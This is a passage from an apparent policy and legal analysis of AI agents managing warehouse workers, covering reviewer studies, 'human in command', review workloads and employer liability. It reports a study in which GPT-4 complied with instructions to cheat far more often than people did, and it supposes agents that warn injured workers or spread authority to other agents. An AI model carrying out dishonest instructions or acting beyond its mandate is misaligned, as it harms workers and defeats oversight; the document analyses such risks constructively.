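Workers also seem to distinguish between a machine that asks them questions and one that judges them. Among PSG applicants who could choose their interviewer and had been told that a person would make the decision, 78 per cent picked the AI. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. By contrast, *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* in which researchers found that workers push back when bots have authority over them. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, explains that human experts feel uncomfortable when software can approve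 or reject their work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, also describes studies in which people rated highly automated interviews differently from human ones on fairness and on how much control they had.

Managers are more positive. In the OECD's employer survey, they often thought that algorithmic tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, though some worried that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. Such impressions are weak evidence either way. PSG's recruiters, for example, wrongly predicted that the AI interviewer would do badly.

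Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms in favour of consulting workers. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes the laboratory experiment, in which workers used a simulated management system that the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed which design they wanted, and could agree on one that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the work. The experiment is decent evidence that the two sides can find a compromise, but weaker evidence that the compromise would perform as they expected, because they agreed on a simulated system and not one running in the factory.

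### What delegating does to the person who delegates

A manager may also ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dice. Participants watched ten rolls and reported the results, earning one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

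In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. The share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they gave the instruction.

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
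| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the result was nearly the same among those who did. The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction makes cheating feel less like cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if I roll a one, report a six".

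Managers usually instruct software by setting a goal. If a warehouse manager sets an AI agent the goal of 10 per cent more output, the agent may issue warnings to workers with injured hands and plan shifts without time for a break, even though the manager never told it to do either. To get the same result from a supervisor, the manager might have to give those orders explicitly.

A human supervisor might also refuse a dishonest instruction. In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or an AI model. They asked the AI to cheat about as often as they asked a person in the dice game, and only slightly more often in a second game about declaring income for tax. But the AI was much more likely to comply. When told to cheat as much as possible at dice, people complied 42 per cent of the time and the AI model GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time, according to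 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax game the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. People who refused to cheat gave up a bonus.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the AI models' instructions. An explicit ban on the specific misreporting in the task, placed directly after the user's request, helped more than general reminders about fairness and integrity. If that holds in workplaces, an employer would have to write a ban for each abuse it can foresee.

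The four AI models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the obedience figures may not describe current models. The result about the dial doesn't depend on the model, since it concerns what people choose to ask for. But the dice game involved only a few cents, far less than what is at stake in a decision about someone's job. Managers also know their staff, can be sued, and leave a record of every instruction they give a machine, which may deter some of them.

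### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States a hiring task. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Everyone first chose without advice, then with recommendations from a simulated AI system that was sometimes neutral and sometimes racially biased.

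Participants showed no significant racial preference without advice or with neutral advice, but biased advice changed their choices. When the system recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the bias was milder and more realistic, they favoured white candidates at a rate not significantly different from the system's. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions.

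The participants were not professional recruiters and had little at stake. Because the candidates were equally good, following the advice was not a mistake in any one case, and only the pattern across many cases was unfair. This makes the experiment more relevant to real review, because a manager who confirms one file at a time can't see that the system sends more files about one group than another.

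Before choosing candidates, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status. This raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for bias training as a remedy.

Professionals behaved differently, though not obviously better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with an AI system's grades. One version of the system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men strongly and Germans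 somewhat. The researchers told participants which version they had, and paid them according to how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task. The researchers could therefore check the decisions against results, which few studies of hiring can do.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They had tended to favour women when working alone. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and they favoured men with the discriminatory system, even though they had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

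But participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always agreeing with the AI. The researchers therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting. Participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. The 13 interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and said they needed better guidance on when to override.

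*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), a summary by the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is awkward for the AI Act because the centre is part of the European Commission, which proposed the Act.

Other evidence suggests that people often resist algorithmic advice. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which judges frequently departed from algorithmic recommendations and people reading medical scans gave AI predictions too little weight. Amazon's warehouse managers kept overriding their staffing system. In some jobs, overriding leads to worse decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation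 ended up with worse hires on average.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Wilson's participants had no strong view of the candidates and adopted the system's preferences. The European professionals had their own views, and money at stake, and mixed the system's preferences with their own. Neither group reliably identified the wrong recommendations, which the law expects a reviewer to do. Reviewers may do better on easier tasks, such as checking an attendance record rather than comparing five careers. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on AI less often when the task was easy.

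### A thousand warnings

Suppose the AI agent at Ana's warehouse proposes 1,000 warnings, a manager must confirm each one, and 5 per cent are wrong. Then 50 workers are about to receive a warning they don't deserve. The 5 per cent is invented, since nobody knows the real figure.

Participants in the American experiment chose against severely biased advice between 9 and 15 per cent of the time. The European professionals departed from a clear recommendation about 45 per cent of the time. Neither group was reviewing warnings, so the rates are only a rough guide. The table assumes that managers cancel right and wrong warnings at the same rate.

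| Share of proposals the manager cancels | Wrong warnings cancelled | Wrong warnings that survive | Correct warnings cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | About 5 | About 45 | About 90 |
| 15% | About 8 | About 42 | About 140 |
| 45% | About 23 | About 27 | About 430 |

If the managers followed the system as closely as the American participants followed mildly biased advice, all or nearly all of the 50 would survive.

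In the last row, only about 27 workers are wrongly warned, but the managers have also cancelled about 430 correct warnings, and 5 per cent of the warnings that go out are still wrong. Cancelling at random reduces errors only by reducing the number of warnings.

A good reviewer cancels most of the wrong warnings and few of the correct ones. If a manager cancelled 40 of the 50 wrong warnings and 10 of the 950 correct ones, 950 would go out, about 1 per cent of them wrong. A manager who cancelled 50 warnings without reading them would have the same override rate, so that rate alone can't show how well a manager reviews.

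Whether a manager can do this depends on what the file contains. Even a manager who rechecked every score, as SB 947 permits, would correct almost no errors like Ana's unless somebody spoke to the worker.

A rule that requires three warnings before dismissal gives far less protection than its designers probably supposed, because one error can cause all three warnings. If each warning had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong in about one case in 8,000. But Ana's warnings had a single cause that lasted all three weeks. When such a cause makes the first warning wrong, it makes the other two wrong as well, so the chance that all three are wrong is close to one in 20.

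### Amazon in Baltimore

An older dispute shows that a power to override reveals little by itself. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported on a 2018 letter from a lawyer for Amazon. According to the letter, the company dismissed "hundreds" of people at one facility between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. Its system tracked each person's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

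Amazon told the radio station KUOW that it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". It said that it coached people who fell short and that supervisors could override the process.

Both accounts can be true, because a system can generate a termination without anyone's input while a supervisor still has the power to stop it. That power protects workers only if supervisors use it in the right cases. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many terminations the system generated, how many of them supervisors cancelled, and what supervisors looked at before letting the rest go through. The dispute concerns practices in 2017 and 2018, so it isn't evidence of how Amazon dismisses people now.

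### Can a reviewer make a flawed tool acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, has the most serious objection to relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting a bad recommendation. Because the policies are written as if they can, he argues, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool and point to the reviewer as its safeguard. The reviewer then takes the blame for errors caused by the choice of tool.

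Green proposes that an agency first have to show that the tool is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could use the tool.

The argument applies well to Ana's manager, although it was about governments, and companies don't owe the public the same justification. Having him there lets the company say that a person decides every dismissal. That makes it easier to defend the actual fault, a threshold that has no exception for illness and that he has no power to change.

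The experiments support Green's first step more clearly for people with a few minutes and no guidance than for people in general. Most of the reviewers in these studies could not question the applicant, look for missing facts or learn afterwards whether they had been right. PSG's recruiters could read the whole transcript, listen to the recording and compare the interview with a test, and their decisions were at least as good with an AI interviewer as without one. When the AI had asked the questions, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. They made the decision themselves from good material, whereas Ana's manager approved one that the AI agent had already made.

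## What must a person do to stay in command of an AI agent?

The manager who confirmed Ana's dismissal could have refused it, but he couldn't change the 85 per cent threshold, and he knew only what the AI agent had put in the file. He took part in the decision but was not in command of the system. European policymakers have talked about a "human in command" since 2017, and they meant more than a person approving the final decision, but they have rarely spelled out what a manager has to do.

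### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "in command" appears in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion the committee adopted on its own initiative on 31 May that year. Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member in charge of the text, wanted people to keep control over machines at all times. She explained in the EESC's press release that this meant both keeping technical control and deciding whether, when and how to use AI, and which tasks to hand over to it.

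According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller thought that people should make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions, as long as a person could explain the machine's reasons.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, took up the phrase through its independent Global Commission on the Future of Work. The commission's 2019 report, *Work for a brighter future*, called for a human-in-command approach in which "final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms". This is stricter than Muller's version. Read literally, it would require a person to approve every parcel assigned to a worker, because each assignment affects their work. The commission probably didn't intend that,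 but it didn't distinguish between decisions that matter and decisions that don't.

The European Social Partners (2020), the EU's name for the main confederations of employers and unions, changed "command" to "control" in their framework agreement on digitalisation. They agreed that employers should guarantee human control over AI in the workplace, and that workers could ask for human intervention or contest the decision when an employer uses AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal. However, they listed these as measures to consider, and left their national members to carry them out within three years. BusinessEurope, which now opposes a law on algorithmic management, signed the agreement. Employers and unions therefore disagree less about the principle than about whether a court should enforce it.

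The ILO has since put rights to explanation, review and human involvement into a treaty, Convention No. 193. The convention covers platform work, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, so it would not apply to Ana's warehouse.

### Command over workers, command over the agent

Labour lawyers commonly divide managerial prerogative into the powers to give orders, to check whether workers follow them, and to punish those who don't. France's Court of Cassation uses the same three powers to decide whether someone is an employee. Few contracts besides employment let one adult give another orders all day.

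If an AI agent uses these powers over workers, a person must have similar powers over the agent and be able to instruct it, check what it did and correct it. Otherwise nobody in the company controls the system that directs its 2,000 workers. The powers differ only in punishment. A manager can't discipline a program, but can narrow its tasks, undo its work or switch it off.

To stay in command of an AI agent, an identified person must keep the power, knowledge and time to set its limits, stop it, refuse or reverse its decisions, and answer for them.

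Engineers distinguish two narrower roles. A "human in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, and a "human on the loop" watches the system and can step in. Someone can fill either role without being in command. Ana's manager was in the loop, and a night supervisor who watches a dashboard of scores is on it, but neither can change the rule that produces the scores. A warehouse director who never sees a task assignment can be in command of all of them if she chose the system, capped the pace, reads reports from the floor and can turn the agent off. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can reverse a high-risk system's output and stop the system. This is closer to being on the loop than to Muller's idea, because it doesn't address whether to hand over the task in the first place.

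### Before, in, after and above the loop

In the seminar note *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, doubted that a general right to a human decision should exist. He argued that research on people and machines doesn't support a blanket ban on automated decisions, and that adding a person sometimes makes matters worse. Lawmakers tend to assume that a person and a machine together combine the strengths of both, but they may combine the weaknesses.

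Adams-Prassl would instead ban automation for a few decisions and involve people at other points. The proposal comes from *Regulating algorithmic management*, a 2023 article he wrote with four Oxford colleagues. The "loop" is the automated process, from the data to the decision.

| Where people come in | What they do | What it might have changed for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | Workers' representatives learn about the system and discuss it with the employer before it starts | Someone asks what happens to a worker who is injured |
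| In the loop | A person takes a meaningful part in the decision | The manager talks to Ana before dismissing her |
| After the loop | The worker gets a meaningful review | Ana explains her injury and the company withdraws the warnings |
| Above the loop | The employer regularly assesses the effects of the whole system | The company notices that many of the people it dismisses had reported injuries |

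The policy blueprint *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) gives an example of involving people "before the loop", while a system is being designed. The telecommunications company BT asked its mobile staff, among others, to help design a program that allocates repair jobs to them. The program matched jobs to people more accurately and saved money, and the workers could still influence their schedules and deal with unforeseen events. This is one favourable case, but it fits the German experiment in which workers and managers could agree on a design.

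Involvement above the loop can reveal patterns that no individual sees. In the 2023 article's example, a pay gap between men and women can grow unnoticed for years if each worker negotiates alone, but a union with everyone's pay data would find it quickly. The same is true of warnings, since Ana knows only about her own hand and perhaps a friend's. The 2026 blueprint would have employers assess their systems every year.

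Adams-Prassl and colleagues would require a person in the loop for only one decision, dismissal. They consider it uniquely harmful. The law already has to identify when a dismissal happens, so a rule can apply at that moment, and the GDPR's exceptions leave it unclear whether a program may dismiss someone. The researchers also expect that if a person had to take part in a large share of decisions, tired reviewers would approve whatever the system recommended.

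The argument about tired reviewers is strong, but requiring a person to decide only at dismissal brings them in late. By the time Ana's file reached the manager, three warnings had nearly settled the matter. A rule that covers only dismissal protects workers if the person deciding has the time and ability to check whether the warnings were justified.

### Giving the agent its orders

A manager who wants to command an AI agent has to decide what it is for and write that down. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, calls this record a "delegation contract", though it is an internal document, not a legal contract. The paper starts from an experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less likely to be right on another task that looked similar. Current models will fail at different things, but the lesson for managers is the same.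 An AI agent that plans shifts well may still be bad at deciding who deserves a warning, even though both jobs use the same scanner log.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. In Holmström's example, a customer-service agent drafts replies about bills and a clerk sends them. Then someone adds a button that sends the draft with one click, and later someone lets the agent change customers' records. Each step looks like a convenience, but together they move the agent from advising to acting. Holmström would treat each step as a new authorisation that needs its own evidence.

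A written mandate for Ana's warehouse could cover Holmström's six points in a page.

| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep packing and loading staffed, with room for every break |
| Permissions | May read the scanner log and change shifts; has no access to payroll |
| Evidence | No proposed warning without the worker's own explanation |
| When to stop and call a person | The worker mentions pain, illness or unfair treatment, or a score falls by a fifth within a week |
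| Degree of autonomy | Assigns tasks alone, only proposes warnings, and prepares a dismissal only if a manager asks |
| Renewal | Every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model |

The software should enforce the limits wherever it can, as Desai and Riedl argued. Limits on quantity help too. If the agent can propose no more than 20 warnings a day, someone has a day to notice a mistake in its rule before it affects more than 20 people.

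The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. In the British version of Ana's case, the target rose without any manager deciding that 2,000 people should work faster. To stay in command, a company would let the agent suggest a new target and have a person adopt or reject it.

### Knowing what it does

A person who learns about the agent's work only from the agent cannot catch what it leaves out. Adams-Prassl's blueprint describes firms that run automated criminal record checks for employers and sometimes attach a stranger's record to an applicant. Hardly anyone checks the reports before they reach the employer. A recruiter could read such a report carefully and still reject an applicant over someone else's record, because only the applicant can point out the mistake.

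To get independent information in the warehouse, the person in command needs to talk to the worker and the supervisor, check the injury book, and look at some workers whom the agent did not report. If a colleague with the same low score got no warning, the person needs to find out why.

A person's ability to stay in command of an AI agent depends heavily on the vendor. The ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), the Director-General's report to the organisation's annual conference, points out that many employers buy ready-made systems and may not understand their logic, accuracy or biases, although they stay responsible for complying with the law. An employer has the most leverage before it signs the purchase contract, when it can insist on access to the logs, the right to test the system with its own cases, and notice before the vendor changes anything.

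The person in command must be competent in both the work and the software. Someone who has never packed a box may not realise that 70 items an hour is a good rate on a day of heavy parcels. The person in command also needs to know enough employment law to recognise that a bandaged hand raises questions about disability. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

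This competence can fade. The ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, warns that excessive or uninformed reliance on automated systems may erode people's reasoning and empathy. A reviewer who only confirms proposals gets little practice at making decisions. Employers could have reviewers decide some cases from the raw evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation. This would keep them in practice. It might also stop them from adopting the system's preferences, which participants in the American hiring experiment did.

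Reviewers also need enough time to check the machine's output, and a reason to use it. Holmström points out that throughput targets reward people for accepting that output quickly, so checking becomes slow, awkward and bad for business. If a company judges its reviewers by how many files they close, they do best by agreeing with the machine.

### Overruling it

A manager can refuse an AI agent's proposal only if they won't be punished for it. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to punish staff who override the system, and any other employer could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law.

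Reversing a decision is harder than refusing one, because other decisions may already depend on it. If a manager cancels Ana's first warning, the agent has to count two warnings instead of three. If she lost an overtime shift because of that warning, the company owes her the pay. An employer can fully reverse a warning only if it can trace what followed from it.

Some decisions cannot really be reversed. The HR news site UNLEASH's *Ask The Analyst* (2026) asked four industry analysts which personnel task they would be last to leave entirely to AI. Kathi Enderes, of the research firm the Josh Bersin Company, would let a process run alone if someone can reverse the decision, someone can audit the reasoning, and a named person owns the outcome. She would not let an agent dismiss people unattended, even if it were 99 per cent accurate, because nobody can undo the errors. At ten dismissals a week,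 a 1 per cent error rate would mean about five mistaken dismissals a year.

Enderes's test is good, but whether a decision is reversible depends on timing. A warning is easy to delete in the week it is issued, but two months later the worker may have lost the job because of it, or quit. Interview scheduling passes the test because the worst result is a new appointment. Shift scheduling is less clear, because a worker who loses a Saturday's wages may miss the rent.

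A company also needs a way to stop the agent that works without the agent's cooperation and that the person on duty may use without asking head office. The obstacle is usually practical, because a supervisor will leave the agent running if stopping it brings the warehouse to a standstill. The company therefore needs a recent rota to fall back on and supervisors who can still hand out work themselves. It also helps to be able to switch off one function, such as warnings, and leave the rest running.

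Finally, one named person has to answer for the agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and workers should know who that person is. The 2026 blueprint would require employers to tell applicants and staff how far people take part in automated decisions, and to describe the competence, authority and accountability of those people. The named person must have power over the agent's settings, or they will be blamed for decisions they cannot change. The operations director who accepted the 85 per cent threshold would be a better choice than Ana's manager.

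### Long chains, other agents and speed

These conditions are easiest to meet when an AI agent takes one step and waits. If it instead takes many steps in a row and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20), and 50 steps only about 60 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes will be harmless. But a manager who approves only the last step won't see, for example, that at step four the agent mistook a day's absence for a day of low output.

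Holmström proposes putting checks where output turns into action, such as before a message goes out or a record changes. In a disciplinary case, that means checking before the first warning, because by the time of dismissal the agent will have based every later step on any early mistake.

AI agents can also instruct other AI agents. Suppose the scheduling agent asks a messaging agent to fill a night shift urgently, and the messaging agent writes to everyone on the staff list, including people on sick leave. No manager ordered this, and neither agent broke its rules. To stay in command, the company has to specify in each agent's mandate which other agents it may instruct, and ensure that no agent can pass on a power it does not have. One log and one stop button should cover all the agents. Holmström describes a similar problem among staff, who assume that someone earlier has checked the work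 they receive from an AI system, when in the end nobody has.

Agents make some kinds of decisions too fast for a person to approve each one. An agent that assigns tasks to 2,000 people makes thousands of decisions an hour. A person can stay in command of it only by setting limits beforehand, building in an automatic stop, and checking a sample of its decisions afterwards. For example, the system could pause and call a manager if it proposes more than ten warnings in an hour.

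AI agents also work when managers don't. The 62 hours from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning make up more than a third of the week. An agent that issues 120 warnings a week at an even rate will send about 44 of them over the weekend. Unless someone on duty can stop it, the company is not in command during that time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee. That is a reason for employers to rely more on limits the agent cannot exceed than on watching what it does, even with another AI system.

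### Ninety hours of review

Suppose the AI agent at Ana's warehouse proposes 120 warnings and 10 dismissals a week. Suppose also that a careful reviewer needs half an hour for each warning, to read the record, speak to the worker and the supervisor, and write down the reasons, and three hours for each dismissal, to hold a proper meeting and check what the worker said. A company can use its own times instead.

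The warnings take 60 hours (120 × 0.5) and the dismissals take 30 (10 × 3), so the company needs 90 hours of review a week. It has one reviewer with 36 hours.

| How the reviewer spends 36 hours | Dismissals | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals first | All 10, in 30 hours | 12, in 6 hours; 108 get no review |
| Warnings first | None | 72; 48 get no review |
| Everything, faster | All 10, at 72 minutes each | All 120, at 12 minutes each |

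Reviewing the dismissals first is the best of these options, because dismissals do the most harm. But the 108 warnings that nobody checked will be in next month's dismissal files. Twelve minutes is enough to read the record behind a warning, but hardly enough to find the worker on the floor and listen to her. If one person spent twenty seconds on each case, as Ana's manager did, they could deal with all 130 in 43 minutes, which makes such quick reviews attractive.

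The company could hire more reviewers. It needs two and a half full-time posts, or three to cover holidays.

The warehouse could divide the warnings among its shift supervisors. If it has 40, each would handle three warnings a week, which takes an hour and a half. Supervisors know the workers and might have seen Ana's bandage. But some hold grudges, so a different person should decide on dismissals. The one reviewer could decide those in 30 hours and use the other six to check a sample of the warnings.

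The company could cap the agent's proposals at what one reviewer can handle, which is 48 warnings and 4 dismissals a week if the ratio between them stays the same. The target itself is probably wrong, though, because the original ten dismissals a week would come to 520 a year, or 26 per cent of the workforce.

It could also ask sooner. Properly reviewing Ana's three warnings and her dismissal would take four and a half hours. A half-hour conversation with her in the first week, when her score first dropped, would have made the other four hours unnecessary.

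Or it could bar the agent from disciplining workers at all. The agent would then tell supervisors which workers' output had fallen, and the supervisors would find out why and decide what to do.

The company could also let the remaining warnings go out without review. It would then be delegating them completely, which California will forbid from July 2027, and it could no longer claim that a person vouches for each one.

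### Too expensive, or only for show?

An AI agent can still save an employer time overall, even with this much human review. Across 2,000 workers, 90 hours of review a week comes to less than three minutes per worker. The review covers only discipline and dismissal, while the agent also draws up rotas and assigns tasks, which nobody has to approve one by one. If it saves each of the 40 supervisors five hours a week on that work, the company saves 200 hours and uses 90 of them for review. The five-hour figure is invented, but an employer that has bought such a system should know the real one.

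The company should also compare this time with what managers would spend without the agent. Managers who discipline people fairly have to hear their side anyway, so the agent doesn't add all of the 90 hours. It does add some, because software makes warnings so easy to produce that there are more of them, while a supervisor who has to write each one by hand lets small lapses pass.

For some employers, automating these decisions still won't be worthwhile. A firm with 30 staff and two warnings a month gains almost nothing by automating the warnings, and would have to maintain a mandate, a log and a trained reviewer. It should use the agent for rotas and leave discipline to people. If the saving disappears as soon as someone listens to the worker, the employer was saving only by skipping that step.

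The more serious objection is that command becomes a formality. A company can write a mandate, appoint a director and train a reviewer, and still approve everything the agent proposes. The studies of reviewers make this likely, and Adams-Prassl and colleagues expect it wherever people have to confirm a large share of decisions. They propose requiring a person for only a few decisions and using limits, appeals and yearly assessments for the rest. This is sound because it reduces the number of approvals while keeping the person in command.

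An employer can also test whether its reviewers catch errors. It can add a few invented files with known faults to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. A second person can also reinvestigate four approved warnings a week from scratch, which takes two hours. If that person keeps finding injuries and broken scanners that the reviewers missed, the reviews are not working, even if the paperwork looks good.

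A union or labour inspector can work out how much time a reviewer has for each case from the reviewer's hours and caseload, without seeing any files. A reviewer with 36 hours for 130 cases, for example, has less than 17 minutes for each. Adams-Prassl's list of what employers should disclose covers the competence, authority and accountability of the people involved, but does not explicitly include their hours or caseload. It should include both. If the figures show that reviewers have too little time, the employer can give them fewer cases or give the agent fewer powers.

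## Who is liable when an AI agent makes a wrongful decision?

If the reviewers at Ana's warehouse are too rushed to catch her wrongful dismissal, she could try to seek compensation in court from the company, the vendor that supplied the AI agent, or the manager who confirmed the dismissal. She can't sue the agent itself. The company is usually the easiest to hold liable, so the newest litigation is about whether the vendor is also liable.

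### The employer's own breach

In many claims, a worker doesn't have to identify an individual wrongdoer inside the company. The company owes the wages and ends the contract, so a court asks what the company did. Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, and a worker similarly doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it. An American worker must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and necessary.

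Buying a practice from someone else doesn't give an employer a defence. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a case about a pension plan that charged women more, the US Supreme Court remarked that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to "corporate shells". Correcting the result later isn't a defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a state agency's written test at about two-thirds of the white rate. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue. A company whose AI agent screens out too many women therefore can't solve the problem by telling recruiters to favour women on the shortlist.

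American workers now get less help from the government with claims of discrimination by AI. Chang (2026) reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Three months later, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. He couldn't change the statute, so workers can still sue on their own.

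### Why vicarious liability fits badly

An employer is vicariously liable only if one of its employees has committed a wrong. An AI agent can't be an employee, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines an employee as a kind of legal agent, and a program can't be a legal agent.

The instrument theory, which treats the program's acts as the company's own, fills most of this gap, but not where the law depends on someone's state of mind. Suppose another warehouse asks for a reference, and the AI agent falsely replies that Ana faked her scans. In many American states, employers who give references are protected from defamation claims unless they act with malice. If a spiteful supervisor had sent the message, the company would lose that protection and be liable. Because a program cannot act from spite, Ana would have to show that the people who let it answer such requests unchecked were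 reckless. Courts could close the gap by asking whether the message would have been wrongful if an employee had sent it. That seems fair, since the company would be no worse off than if it had used staff.

An employer is still vicariously liable for the wrongs of employees who work with the system, such as a personnel officer who uploads the wrong worker's record. It usually isn't vicariously liable for the vendor's engineers, because they work for an independent business, but its non-delegable duties can make it liable for their carelessness about safety.

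### Choosing and supervising the system

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising someone unfit for the job, such as a driver whose licence it never checked. Similar reasoning might apply to an AI agent if a company buys a system without asking how the vendor tested it, ignores complaints about it, or installs an update without testing it.

But many American courts accept a claim for negligent supervision only if the supervised person committed a recognised wrong, which is again a problem when the wrongdoer isn't a person. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by claiming ordinary negligence, that the company was careless when it installed the system. Even then, courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses such as a lost job, and workers' compensation usually replaces lawsuits over injuries. Proof that the company never tested its system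 will probably help Ana more as evidence in a discrimination claim.

### "The AI did it by itself"

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else's carelessness.

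Suppose the AI agent notices that workers who visit the first-aid room score lower the following week, and begins warning them before their scores drop. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent came up with this on its own. It might defeat a negligence claim by showing that it tested the agent, read samples of its warnings and had no reason to expect this. That wouldn't defeat a disparate impact claim, because foresight doesn't matter there.

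AB 316 probably changes little for employers, who would have lost the argument under the instrument theory anyway. It may matter more to vendors, who could otherwise argue that they were no longer responsible for a system that kept learning after the sale. Connecticut's rule is narrower. Employers there have been barred from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

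### When an honest manager acts on a tainted file

Some claims, such as retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, depend on the reason for a decision. A manager may honestly approve a recommendation that relies on information from someone dishonest. Courts in Britain and the United States have had to decide whose reason counts.

Kamaljeet Jhuti, a new employee of Royal Mail, told her line manager in 2013 that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then set her impossible targets and created a false picture of poor performance. Another manager, whom Jhuti was too ill to meet, accepted that picture in good faith and dismissed her. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the real reason for the dismissal was the whistleblowing. Lord Wilson wrote that if someone above the worker hides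 the true reason behind an invented one, the court must "penetrate through the invention".

American lawyers call this the "cat's paw" problem, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One gave him a warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. The head of personnel reviewed his file and dismissed him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to the worker's dismissal or other punishment, and the act is a sufficiently direct ("proximate") cause of it. The head of personnel's own review and judgment did not by themselves protect the hospital from liability.

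Both rulings apply easily if a person misuses an AI agent. Suppose Ana complains about a blocked fire exit, and her supervisor responds by sending her the heaviest parcels and recording them as light. Her score falls, the AI agent warns her, and a manager confirms her dismissal. The supervisor's motive should still count, even though the agent's calculation is accurate and the manager is honest, because neither the agent nor the manager checked for it.

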